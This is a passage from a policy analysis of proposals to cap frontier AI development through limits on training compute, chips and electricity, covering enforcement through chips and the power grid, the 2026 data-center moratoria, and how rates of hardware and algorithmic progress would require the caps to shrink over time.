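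A limit per company would cover all its sites, including rented ones, if officials could find out who was renting what. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating frontier developers as companies, perhaps once their yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. This is a threshold for regulation rather than a cap, but a cap could define a company the same way. Officials would have to decide whether rented cloud machines count towards the provider's limit or the tenant's, and how to treat subsidiaries and joint ventures.

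A national limit leaves those decisions to each government, so it suits a treaty. But it doesn't separately limit the size of the largest training run. Five companies could share a national limit of 10 GW equally, or one could use all of it.

The same problem arises if companies can trade their allowances. Suppose a country issues permits for 10 GW. A company that could earn $2 million a year from another megawatt would buy a permit for it from one that could earn only $1 million, and total power use would stay the same. Trading answers much of Hayek's objection to central planning, and it suits a government that wants to limit total electricity use. A government worried about one dangerous model would also need to limit how many permits a single developer could hold.

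Any cap on electricity would cover a lot of harmless computing unless it had exemptions. Exempting facilities below a minimum size is simple, but a large bank or weather service could exceed that size. Exempting facilities by use is fairer but harder to police with an electricity meter. Counting only AI chips would exclude most ordinary servers, but not the AI systems that hospitals and carmakers use.

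### Four proposals with numbers

Four proposals would cap AI to stop developers from building systems that people can't control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the draft treaty that would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Superintelligence means AI substantially better than people at every mental task. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for national limits first and a treaty later. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", controls on chips that would prevent training above some limit.

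Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in these proposals:

| Rule | Scher | Aguirre | Miotti | Al Ramiah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | No separate limit | Licence for changes that increase capability | No separate limit |
| Training needs a licence or monitoring above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
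| Computing speed banned above | None given | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s | None given |
| Oversight of hardware begins above | 16 H100s | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s | None given |

The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than the others. They mention 10^25 as a threshold that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny, which is milder than a ban.

The bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Aguirre chose 10^27 operations because it was larger than any existing training run, so developers could still make their runs about ten times larger. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 is about a hundredth of a recent frontier run, and lower than the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues set it that low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they expect better methods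 to get more capability from each operation. Aguirre accepts that a cap is a blunt tool and that, unless it is quite low, it probably wouldn't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. *Keep the Future Human* therefore adds strict legal liability and safety licensing.

Miotti's proposed limit has also changed. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommended a worldwide limit of 10^24 operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. The later plan allows 1,000 times as much.

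A cap also needs a rule for what to count. Aguirre would include every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the training of any larger model that supplied its training data. This closes the distillation gap described earlier, but a company that trained on answers from a competitor's model would need the competitor's figures to calculate its own. The draft treaty counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, to stop companies from reducing the count by switching to a different number format.

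### Why the draft treaty stops at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly by working backwards from their limits on training. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, an owner of 16 unregistered H100s could perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring would begin, in about a week, but would need two years to perform 10^24, where the ban would begin.

In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so few private individuals would own that many. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues consider even 16 a challenge for inspectors, but say the limit might have to fall to eight.

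A group of chips also needs registration if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit makes it harder to train a large model across many small sites. Chips in different places count as one group if they work together or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, much faster than an ordinary internet connection.

Governments would have 120 days to move every larger group of chips into declared facilities. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Large data centers could stay in place and remain privately owned. The owner of 50 chips might have to send them to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

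Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could keep running existing models, and the treaty organisation could allow larger training runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Because limits on computing alone would leave developers free to find better methods, the treaty would also ban much research on AI algorithms. This ban would be far more restrictive than any limit on chips or electricity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary.

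### Who benefits from a cap

A low cap could protect today's leading companies. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Under the draft treaty, companies could keep selling these models, but no newcomer could legally train one with that many operations. The leaders would lose the chance to improve their products, but they would no longer risk being overtaken.

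Licences and paperwork help large companies in another way. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators, so a law that required them would turn an expense into an advantage over cheaper competitors. The argument is about safety rules in general, but a permit system for electricity could have the same effect. If officials gave out permits based on past electricity use, the companies that built first would get a valuable asset for free, and newcomers would have to buy from them. An auction would be fairer to newcomers, although the richest companies would probably still win most of the permits.

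The burden on everyone else depends on the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that one plan to regulate AI chips would raise their price by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. On those figures, a year of falling prices would more than offset the increase. But this comparison covers only chip prices, and the main loss from a ban on training is the benefits of the better models it prevents. Scher and colleagues list those lost benefits among the drawbacks of their treaty, along with costs to industry and financial markets, and argue that the danger of superintelligence outweighs them. Someone who considers that danger remote would have little reason to accept the treaty.

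### From operations per second to megawatts

A limit on computing speed converts easily into a limit on electrical power. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 100,000 of them. At the rated server power of 1.275 kW per chip, those chips need about 130 MW. If cooling and other overhead multiply this by 1.3, the total is about 170 MW. The table gives the power needed before this overhead.

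| Rated speed, 16-bit | Role in the proposals | H100s | Power with H100s | Power with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | Scher: registration | 16 | 0.02 MW | 0.01 MW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Miotti: licence | 100 | 0.13 MW | 0.07 MW |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre: oversight | 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Miotti: ban | 10,000 | 13 MW | 7 MW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre: ban | 100,000 | 130 MW | 67 MW |

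A power limit of 130 MW would match Aguirre's cap only for H100s. A developer with GB200s could stay within that limit and still reach nearly twice the speed the cap allows.

The number format matters as much as the chip. At 8-bit precision, 50,000 H100s are enough for 10^20 FLOP/s. Differences in format easily cause confusion, as in Aguirre's conversion of 10^18 FLOP/s to about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The figure of 100 makes sense only if the B200s work with shorter numbers than the H100s. In the same format, chips of that generation are only about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so about 400 would be needed.

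In Aguirre's proposal, 10^20 FLOP/s is also a limit on the computing behind one model's outputs, so it doesn't translate directly into a limit on a building. Colossus 2 has about 15 times that speed, but if its operator ran thousands of separate copies of a model on a few chips each, every copy would presumably be far below the limit. A 130 MW limit on each site would forbid Colossus 2 whether it ran one very large system or answered simple questions for a billion people.

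President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used the same 10^20 FLOP/s threshold for a milder rule. Companies had to report any single data center that could reach that speed and had a fast internal network. The law firm Fenwick pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that developers were learning to train models across several clusters, each of which might fall below the threshold.

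Limiting a cluster's speed can also make a limit on total training compute almost redundant. At 40% utilisation, a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s takes about nine and a half months to perform 10^27 operations. A cluster rated at 10^19 FLOP/s, the limit in *A Narrow Path*, takes nearly eight years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

### Enforcement through the chips

All four proposals rely mainly on chips for enforcement. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes how this could begin in one country. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 operations. Within about a year, it would require them to register runs above 10^25. Chipmakers would have to build in a control that makes chips in clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s get regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep running. Countries that make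 advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency that could raise or lower the limits.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose similar locks, together with quotas on chip production. A quota would limit the world's total computing power before anyone had to search for data centers, but it would also limit the supply for harmless uses.

The proposals differ on how soon such locks could work. Aguirre argues that today's chips already have the hardware for a first version, and notes that Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone. Scher and colleagues expect that locks able to withstand a determined government will take another two to five years to develop, and one to two more to fit to existing chips. Both could be right, because a lock that deters a company may not stop an intelligence agency. Scher and colleagues would therefore move the chips to places where inspectors can watch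 them.

### Enforcement through the grid

A utility or regulator could enforce limits through the electricity supply, without changing any chips. It could require a developer to disclose what a site is for, attach conditions to the site's grid connection, reduce its supply or disconnect it. Governments already do some of this to data centers for other purposes.

Hydro-Québec, a public utility in Canada, has a separate customer class for cryptocurrency mining. It covers businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of mining equipment, enough to run and cool about 30 H100s. Customers have to declare this use when they apply for a connection, and the utility can refuse an incomplete or incorrect application. If it discovers within five years of connection that a customer who declared another use is mining cryptocurrency, it can apply different charges. This is a useful precedent because the class depends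 on what the computers do. A similar rule could require large data centers to declare whether they will train frontier models. The penalty would have to be much larger, though, because higher charges would hardly deter a company that expected to make billions from an undeclared model.

Singapore rations data center capacity directly by inviting companies to compete for a fixed amount. One round offered at least 200 MW, with more available for projects that use new sources of green energy. 200 MW would support about 120,000 H100s and their cooling. A government could add AI safety to the selection criteria, but it would need specialists to judge the applications.

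Ireland requires new data centers to provide new generating capacity, including some that can run on demand. This helps the grid, but it could make cutting off grid power a less effective way to enforce a cap, since a site with its own power plant may be able to keep running after the utility disconnects it. A government that wanted both the new capacity and the ability to shut sites down would have to make its orders apply to on-site generators too.

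Grid operators wouldn't have to judge whether a model is dangerous, which they aren't qualified to do. Utilities already wait for a building or fire inspector's approval before they connect some new buildings. An AI regulator could likewise issue a certificate, and the utility would only need to check that the developer had one.

Conditions are most useful before a site opens, when the developer needs something from the utility. Once the site is running, the utility can order curtailment, a temporary cut in the electricity a customer may use. Suppose a 500 MW site uses 200 MW for training and 300 MW to answer users. If the utility ordered a 200 MW cut, the operator could pause training and leave its other services running, or it could slow its chatbots and continue training. From outside, the utility could check only the site's total use, so it could not tell which the operator had done.

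Disconnection is simpler but can do more damage. The same building may run services for hospitals or banks, so officials would need to know in advance which services they would be shutting off. Batteries and backup generators could also keep the chips running for a while. Suddenly losing a very large customer can destabilise the grid, as the disturbance in Virginia showed, so a planned shutdown would probably have to reduce the load in stages.

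### The moratoria of 2026

The strictest limits on data centers in the United States have come from anger about electricity bills. In mid-July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centers (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). Governor Kathy Hochul's office said it applies to "hyperscale" data centers, which serve the largest technology companies. The moratorium is due to last a year, while the state studies energy demand and works out how to make data centers pay more for electricity or supply their own.

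By early August, 127 other American jurisdictions had similar moratoria, and further restrictions had been proposed at the state and federal levels. Opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In one survey, 71% of Americans opposed data center construction in their area, up from 42% a year earlier.

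Korolov identifies energy costs as the main reason. One group of university researchers expects data centers to raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030, and by as much as 57% in some states. The New York moratorium and the policies in Singapore and Ireland address bills, grids and natural resources. Of the measures discussed here, only the four proposals and Biden's revoked reporting rule were designed for AI itself.

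How well a moratorium works depends on its purpose. If New York's moratorium sends a data center to Ohio, New Yorkers may still avoid some of the cost of new power lines. But the moratorium would not have limited AI, because people in New York can use a model trained in Ohio. A ban on new buildings also lets owners of existing ones install better chips.

### The case against limiting electricity use

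The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposes bans and caps on data centers. Its *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* argues that high electricity use is a problem only if it causes a specific harm, such as higher household bills or blackouts, and that governments should then address that harm. According to International Energy Agency figures it cites, data centers will account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

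ITIF points out that similar growth in data centers affects electricity bills differently from region to region. In some regions, utilities pay power plants to be available for forecast demand, so households can pay more before anyone has built the data center. In others, power plants earn money only for the electricity they deliver. ITIF would change such rules and reward data centers that use less power when the grid is under stress. It also wants the government to measure energy used per unit of computing work, because total consumption doesn't show whether a site has become wasteful or more productive.

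This is a strong argument against a moratorium meant to reduce bills, since better pricing could protect households without stopping construction. It is much weaker against a cap meant to limit AI. Scher and colleagues name a specific harm, human extinction, and want to restrict productive computing as well as wasteful computing. If a site doubled its work per kilowatt-hour, ITIF would count that as a success, while Scher and colleagues would see a reason to lower the cap. ITIF treats some objections to electricity use as a proxy for scepticism about the scale or pace of AI. That is accurate for caps designed to slow AI, but it doesn't show that the caps are wrong.

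### Moving abroad or off the grid

A national cap on electricity would give developers a reason to build abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

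One proposed response to countries that stay outside a treaty capping AI is to deny them chips and chipmaking equipment. Electricity can't be withheld in the same way, because almost any country can build a power plant. A developer can also bypass the utility by burning gas on its own land to generate power, but it still needs chips.

Supporters of grid rules reply that electricity should be one layer of control among several. If a developer had a 30% chance of evading chip tracking and an independent 50% chance of evading grid rules, it would have only a 15% chance of evading both. But a government able to smuggle 100,000 chips could probably also build a private power plant, so grid rules would add much less protection against the most capable cheats. They would be more useful against ordinary companies, which want a cheap and reliable connection and have a lot to lose by lying on the application.

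### The American and Chinese talks

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of the treaty and give each a veto. Axios reported that after a summit between the two countries in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In its account of the talks, China said that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

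No reported outcome of either meeting limited training, chips or electricity, or allowed either country to inspect the other's data centers. But the incident channel resembles the first stage of the plan Scher and colleagues propose for reaching their treaty. The plan begins with transparency and confidence-building and leaves the full restrictions until later.

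## Correcting the measure as hardware and algorithms improve

A cap fixed in megawatts would allow more AI every year, because engineers keep getting more operations out of each unit of electricity and more capability out of each operation. A regulator who wanted to hold AI at its present level would have to keep lowering the cap, and would need to estimate how fast to lower it.

### Effective compute

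Researchers combine these improvements into a quantity they call effective compute. It is the number of operations a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some base year. The rate at which a site delivers it is:

*E* = *P* × *h* × *u* × *a*

*P* is the power the site draws, *h* is hardware efficiency in rated operations per joule (a joule is one watt for one second), and *u* is utilisation. The last term, *a*, is an algorithmic multiplier that starts at 1 in the base year. If better methods reach the same capability with a third of the operations, *a* rises to 3.

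For the 1 GW site full of H100s described earlier, *h* is about 1.5 trillion operations per joule after allowing for cooling, and *u* is 0.4. The site therefore delivers about 6 × 10^20 operations a second in the base year.

Suppose that *h* grows 1.4-fold a year, *a* grows threefold and utilisation stays the same. The effective compute from a gigawatt then grows 4.2-fold a year (1.4 × 3), or about 74-fold over three years. To hold effective compute constant, the cap has to fall by 76% a year, from 1,000 MW to 238 MW after one year, 57 MW after two and 13.5 MW after three.

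Utilisation and cooling matter much less in the long run than chips and algorithms, which are the only factors whose gains can keep compounding. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a site that starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, and perfect cooling would give it another factor of 1.3.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, better algorithms and growing investment to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A cap on power would restrain only the investment. The multiplication also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, but they may not.

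### How fast chips improve

Hardware efficiency is the easier rate to measure, because it is a chip's rated speed divided by its rated power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) calculated this for leading AI chips at 16-bit precision and found that efficiency had doubled every two years. The H100 reached 1.4 trillion operations per joule, counting only the chip's own power.

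Newer chips fit the trend. Nvidia announced the GB200 two years after the H100, and by the server-level figures given earlier, it does 1.75 to 1.9 times as much computing per watt, an improvement of 32–39% a year. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI's power tripled annually while its computing capacity grew about fourfold. This also seems to fit the trend, but it isn't independent evidence, because Epoch AI calculated the capacity from the power and an assumed mix of chips.

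Much larger improvements often come from a change in what people count. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) lists a peak of 18 trillion operations per joule for training on Nvidia's 2026 chip, the R200, or 13 times the H100's figure. The R200's figure is based on 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and it includes operations that the chip can skip. The paper uses just 1 trillion operations per joule for its own calculations.

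IT-Online reports an even bigger jump, with Nvidia's GB300 systems producing up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation. This figure is for inference, includes better software and describes the most favourable case. It may still be right, since inference depends on more than rated speed. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

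Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents per unit of rated computing capacity rose about 1.8-fold in a year. If operations per joule also rose 1.4-fold, each unit of electricity could support roughly 2.5 times as much agent work as a year before. An annual correction of 1.4 is therefore reasonable for a cap on training but too low for a cap on agent work.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress can't be measured directly, so researchers infer it by comparing models from different dates. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5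 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to three.

This historical estimate treats all developers at a given date as if they had equally good methods. Anson Ho, its lead author, discusses this weakness in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and accepts that correcting it might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

The other common method is to pick a level of capability, plot the least computing any model needed to reach it at each date, and measure how quickly that amount falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Scher, did this for many levels. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted was about 60-fold.

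These lines rest on very few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training operations. If that rate held for a year, the operations needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Anson Ho gives this as an example of a result nobody should believe.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to get more data by placing models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. Its estimates range from no progress to a 50-fold fall each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability, with a central estimate of about ninefold for models at the frontier of algorithmic quality.

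After reviewing this work, Anson Ho guessed that the computing needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess includes post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant), which earlier estimates mostly miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious range of two- to sixfold.

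Threefold is therefore near the low end of current estimates and tenfold is closer to the middle, but the evidence for either is poor. The estimates also measure slightly different things. Scher measured how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability fell. That is the right rate for a cap meant to prevent developers from reaching a known capability, but it may be the wrong one for predicting how fast the frontier would advance under a cap.

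### Gains that appear only at large scale

According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where those gains came from. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold that multiplying the separate gains would have given.

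The missing efficiency seemed to depend on the scale of training. The researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the size of a notable model's training run in 2023, gave a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to an early form of the Transformer.

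Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the idea with an algorithm that saves a factor of 2 in a run of 10^15 operations and a factor of 1,000 in a run of 10^25. Anyone who tested it only on small models would think it was a minor improvement.

With every change included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a developer limited to runs of 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

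Researchers measured all the rates above while developers were rapidly increasing the size of their training runs. If much of the progress came from using the same few inventions at larger scale, a cap that stopped this growth would also stop much of the progress, so regulators could lower the cap more slowly. Small hidden sites would benefit least from those inventions.

Relying on this would be risky, though. Gundlach and colleagues' own training runs used less than about 10^18 operations, and their LSTM runs used less than 10^17, so their figures for 2023 extrapolate the LSTM's trend by roughly five orders of magnitude. They also ran no experiments on training data, and Anson Ho thinks better data may explain much of the progress. In the year before Ho's essay, capability kept rising even though training runs barely grew, and better data would explain that more easily than gains from scale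 would.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of increasingly large modern models becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when measured against a standard Transformer. A law that tied its cap to "algorithmic progress" without naming a baseline would leave the rate open to dispute.

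### How far a cap would have to fall

The table applies these rates to a cap that starts at 1 GW. Four rows use 1.4 for hardware. The treaty row uses 6% a year for hardware and 50% for algorithms. Parshall reports that Rahman assumes this slower progress under an agreement like the draft treaty.

| Assumption | Algorithms, per year | Combined, per year | Work done by 1 GW after three years | Cut needed each year | Cap after three years |
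|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress under a treaty | 1.5× | 1.6× | 4× | 37% | 249 MW |
| Low end of Ho's range | 2× | 2.8× | 22× | 64% | 46 MW |
| Usual historical rate | 3× | 4.2× | 74× | 76% | 13.5 MW |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 14× | 2,700× | 93% | 0.4 MW |
| High end of Ho's range | 50× | 70× | 343,000× | 99% | 0.003 MW |

Rahman's 6% is the improvement in computing per dollar. Using it here assumes that improvement in computing per joule would slow by the same amount. The 50% is also an assumption, since no government has tried to restrain AI research in this way.

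A cap that starts at 1 GW and shrinks at the historical rate would fall below 10 MW, the smallest size outsiders can reliably recognise, in a little over three years. It would take less than two years at Ho's best guess and about ten at the treaty rate.

However, a treaty that succeeded in slowing progress would make inspectors' work harder by giving someone with a few hidden chips more time to use them. A developer shouldn't start a very long training run if a later, shorter one with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall calculates the longest run worth starting as 1 divided by the sum of the growth rates of hardware, algorithms and spending. That is about four and a half months at recent rates and about two years at Rahman's treaty rates.

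Better chips also make hidden sites harder to notice. Parshall estimates that newer Nvidia servers could match the computing capacity of 16 H100s using 15 to 18 kW instead of 26 kW, which would put more ordinary businesses in the range of power use that inspectors have to check.

### Energy per answer

The energy needed to answer a question has fallen at a different rate, so a cap on total AI use needs a different correction. Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the energy for a median text prompt to the Gemini app fell 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. One megawatt-hour could therefore cover about 4.2 million such prompts, up from about 126,000 a year earlier.

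That is one company's account of its own product, and it describes the median prompt, while a long task for an agent can use far more. The fall also has several causes, such as more efficient models and busier machines, so it shouldn't serve as a value for *a*.

A Stanford-led team's *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) accounted for quality by dividing a model's accuracy on a set of questions by the power it drew. For models small enough to run on a personal computer, the ratio improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the ratio rises little when a model becomes able to answer much harder questions.

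*The Price of Progress* (2025) makes another estimate of algorithmic progress, using the falling price of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of using these models close to the cost of running them. Dividing the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs leaves the part due to better algorithms, about threefold a year according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. But this estimate relies on two benchmarks and a small group of models over a short period, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cautions.

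Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Because the range is so wide, a regulator's best option is probably to measure each year how much energy a fixed set of tasks uses. The set would have to include long agent tasks as well as short questions.

### Capability without a larger training run

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to "reasoning" models, which work longer on each answer, had about the same benefit as a tenfold increase in training operations. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Ranking the two by training operations would therefore wrongly place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

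A limit on a site's total power still restricts this kind of improvement, because longer answers use more electricity, but a limit on training operations does not.

Distillation also weakens the link between training computing and ability. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training computing. The usual count leaves out the operations used to train the larger model, so it overstates the gain in efficiency. Because distillation needs a larger model to learn from, it makes it easier to catch up with the frontier but does less to help a developer pass it.

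Copying a finished model takes almost no computing, and open-weight developers are now close behind the leaders. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

General algorithmic progress can't explain such a short lag if the followers have far less computing. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training operations would need about two years to catch up. Even with a tenfold yearly gain, it would need a year. Either the followers use more computing than that, or they learn from the leaders' models and methods. Either way, a cap that applied only to the few largest companies might delay the spread of a capability by only a few months.

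### Why the largest sites still matter

Developers still need large data centers despite these improvements. The operations used to train frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. As of 2025, the power needed to train them was doubling every year, even though Epoch AI finds that chips were becoming 40% more efficient. Developers have combined better algorithms with more computing, and a company that stopped buying chips would have had to rely on the algorithms alone.

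Companies have also used efficiency gains to expand AI use. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it. This helps explain why total electricity use keeps rising while the energy per answer falls. Rising electricity use is therefore still good evidence that the industry is growing, though it usually understates the growth.

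Rising demand doesn't make a fixed cap any stricter over time, though. Without a cap, developers use both efficiency gains and more electricity, and a cap would limit only their electricity use.

A better argument for a fixed cap is that researchers need computing to find new algorithms. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Other ideas can fail in small experiments but work in large ones, so developers who couldn't run large experiments might never discover some of the best methods. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

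The evidence is mixed on how much a cap would slow algorithmic progress. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the past innovations in the catalogue described earlier. A cap would probably slow progress but not stop it, so regulators would still have to lower the cap, but perhaps by less than 76% a year.

### Scheduled reductions

The simplest remedy is to write the reductions into the law. Companies would know years in advance how much power they could use, and officials wouldn't have to win a new political fight every year.

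The schedule could easily be wrong. Suppose a law cuts the cap by 76% a year to offset an expected 4.2-fold annual gain in efficiency. After two years, developers would have 11 times the intended effective compute if the annual gain were actually 14-fold, and about a seventh of the intended amount if it were only 1.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a schedule written in 2023 would probably have been too lenient.

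Cutting power is also a crude way to deal with better hardware, because chips already in a building don't become more efficient. After a 76% cut, an owner who kept the same chips would gain only from the threefold improvement in algorithms and would have about 71% of the original effective compute, while an owner who replaced them with newer chips would still have 100%. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, the cut would also leave about $23 billion of buildings and equipment idle at a 1 GW site after the first year.

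A cap in H100-equivalents accounts for faster hardware, since a chip that is twice as fast counts twice. The cap would still have to fall by 67% a year to offset algorithmic progress at its historical rate. Megawatts would remain useful for checking a site's declared number of chips.

### Indexing the cap to a benchmark

A regulator could measure progress instead of predicting it. Each year, officials would look for the smallest amount of computing anyone had used to reach a reference score. If that amount fell from 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^25, they would divide the cap by five.

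The comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 shows how badly this could fail with only two models. Officials could use the median of several reference scores and limit how far the cap can move in a year. A combined scale such as the one in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* would help when individual tests become too easy, but developers can still train models to do well on tests without making them much more useful.

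Officials would also need reliable figures for training operations, which companies often keep secret. An index would give them another reason for secrecy, because a developer that revealed a more efficient method would lower its own cap. The index would also lag behind progress, because officials could learn that a capable model can be trained with less computation only after someone had done it.

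### Combining power with capability tests

Regulators could use physical inputs to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens next. The European Commission's power to designate models below the EU's training threshold works in a similar way. This approach reduces the damage from a mistake in the physical threshold. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models go through unnecessary tests. If it is too high, officials can still act on a model that worries them, provided they know about it.

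The drawback of tests, compared with a cap, is that they come after at least part of the training, when a dangerous model may already exist and someone may copy it. Developers could test repeatedly during training and stop when a model reached some limit, but this would work only at sites that inspectors knew about. Repeated testing also wouldn't satisfy Scher and colleagues, who set a low cap because they doubt that anyone can say in advance how much training is dangerous.

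### Limiting research

The draft treaty's ban on much algorithmic research would lower *a* directly, and no other remedy slows the drift itself. In the table, the cap falls by 76% a year with historical progress but by only 37% with progress under a treaty. The slower reduction would make the rest of the system far easier to run.

The ban would also be the hardest to enforce. Researchers can write down an idea in a few pages and test many ideas on a handful of chips, and inspectors can't meter either activity as they can electricity. The ban would also cover much harmless work, including attempts to make AI use less energy. If the argument about scale is right, limits on large experiments might partly substitute for the ban by slowing research without anyone having to police ideas. How much they would slow it is still an open question.

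### How low a cap can go

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if algorithms keep improving, controls on computing will probably become infeasible eventually, for example when a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. The training run described earlier took 73 days on 20,000 H100s. For one H100 to do the same job in the same time, the number of operations needed would have to fall 20,000-fold. That would take about nine years if algorithms improved threefold a year, four years at tenfold and 24 years at the treaty rate. It could take much longer if the largest gains appear only at large scale.

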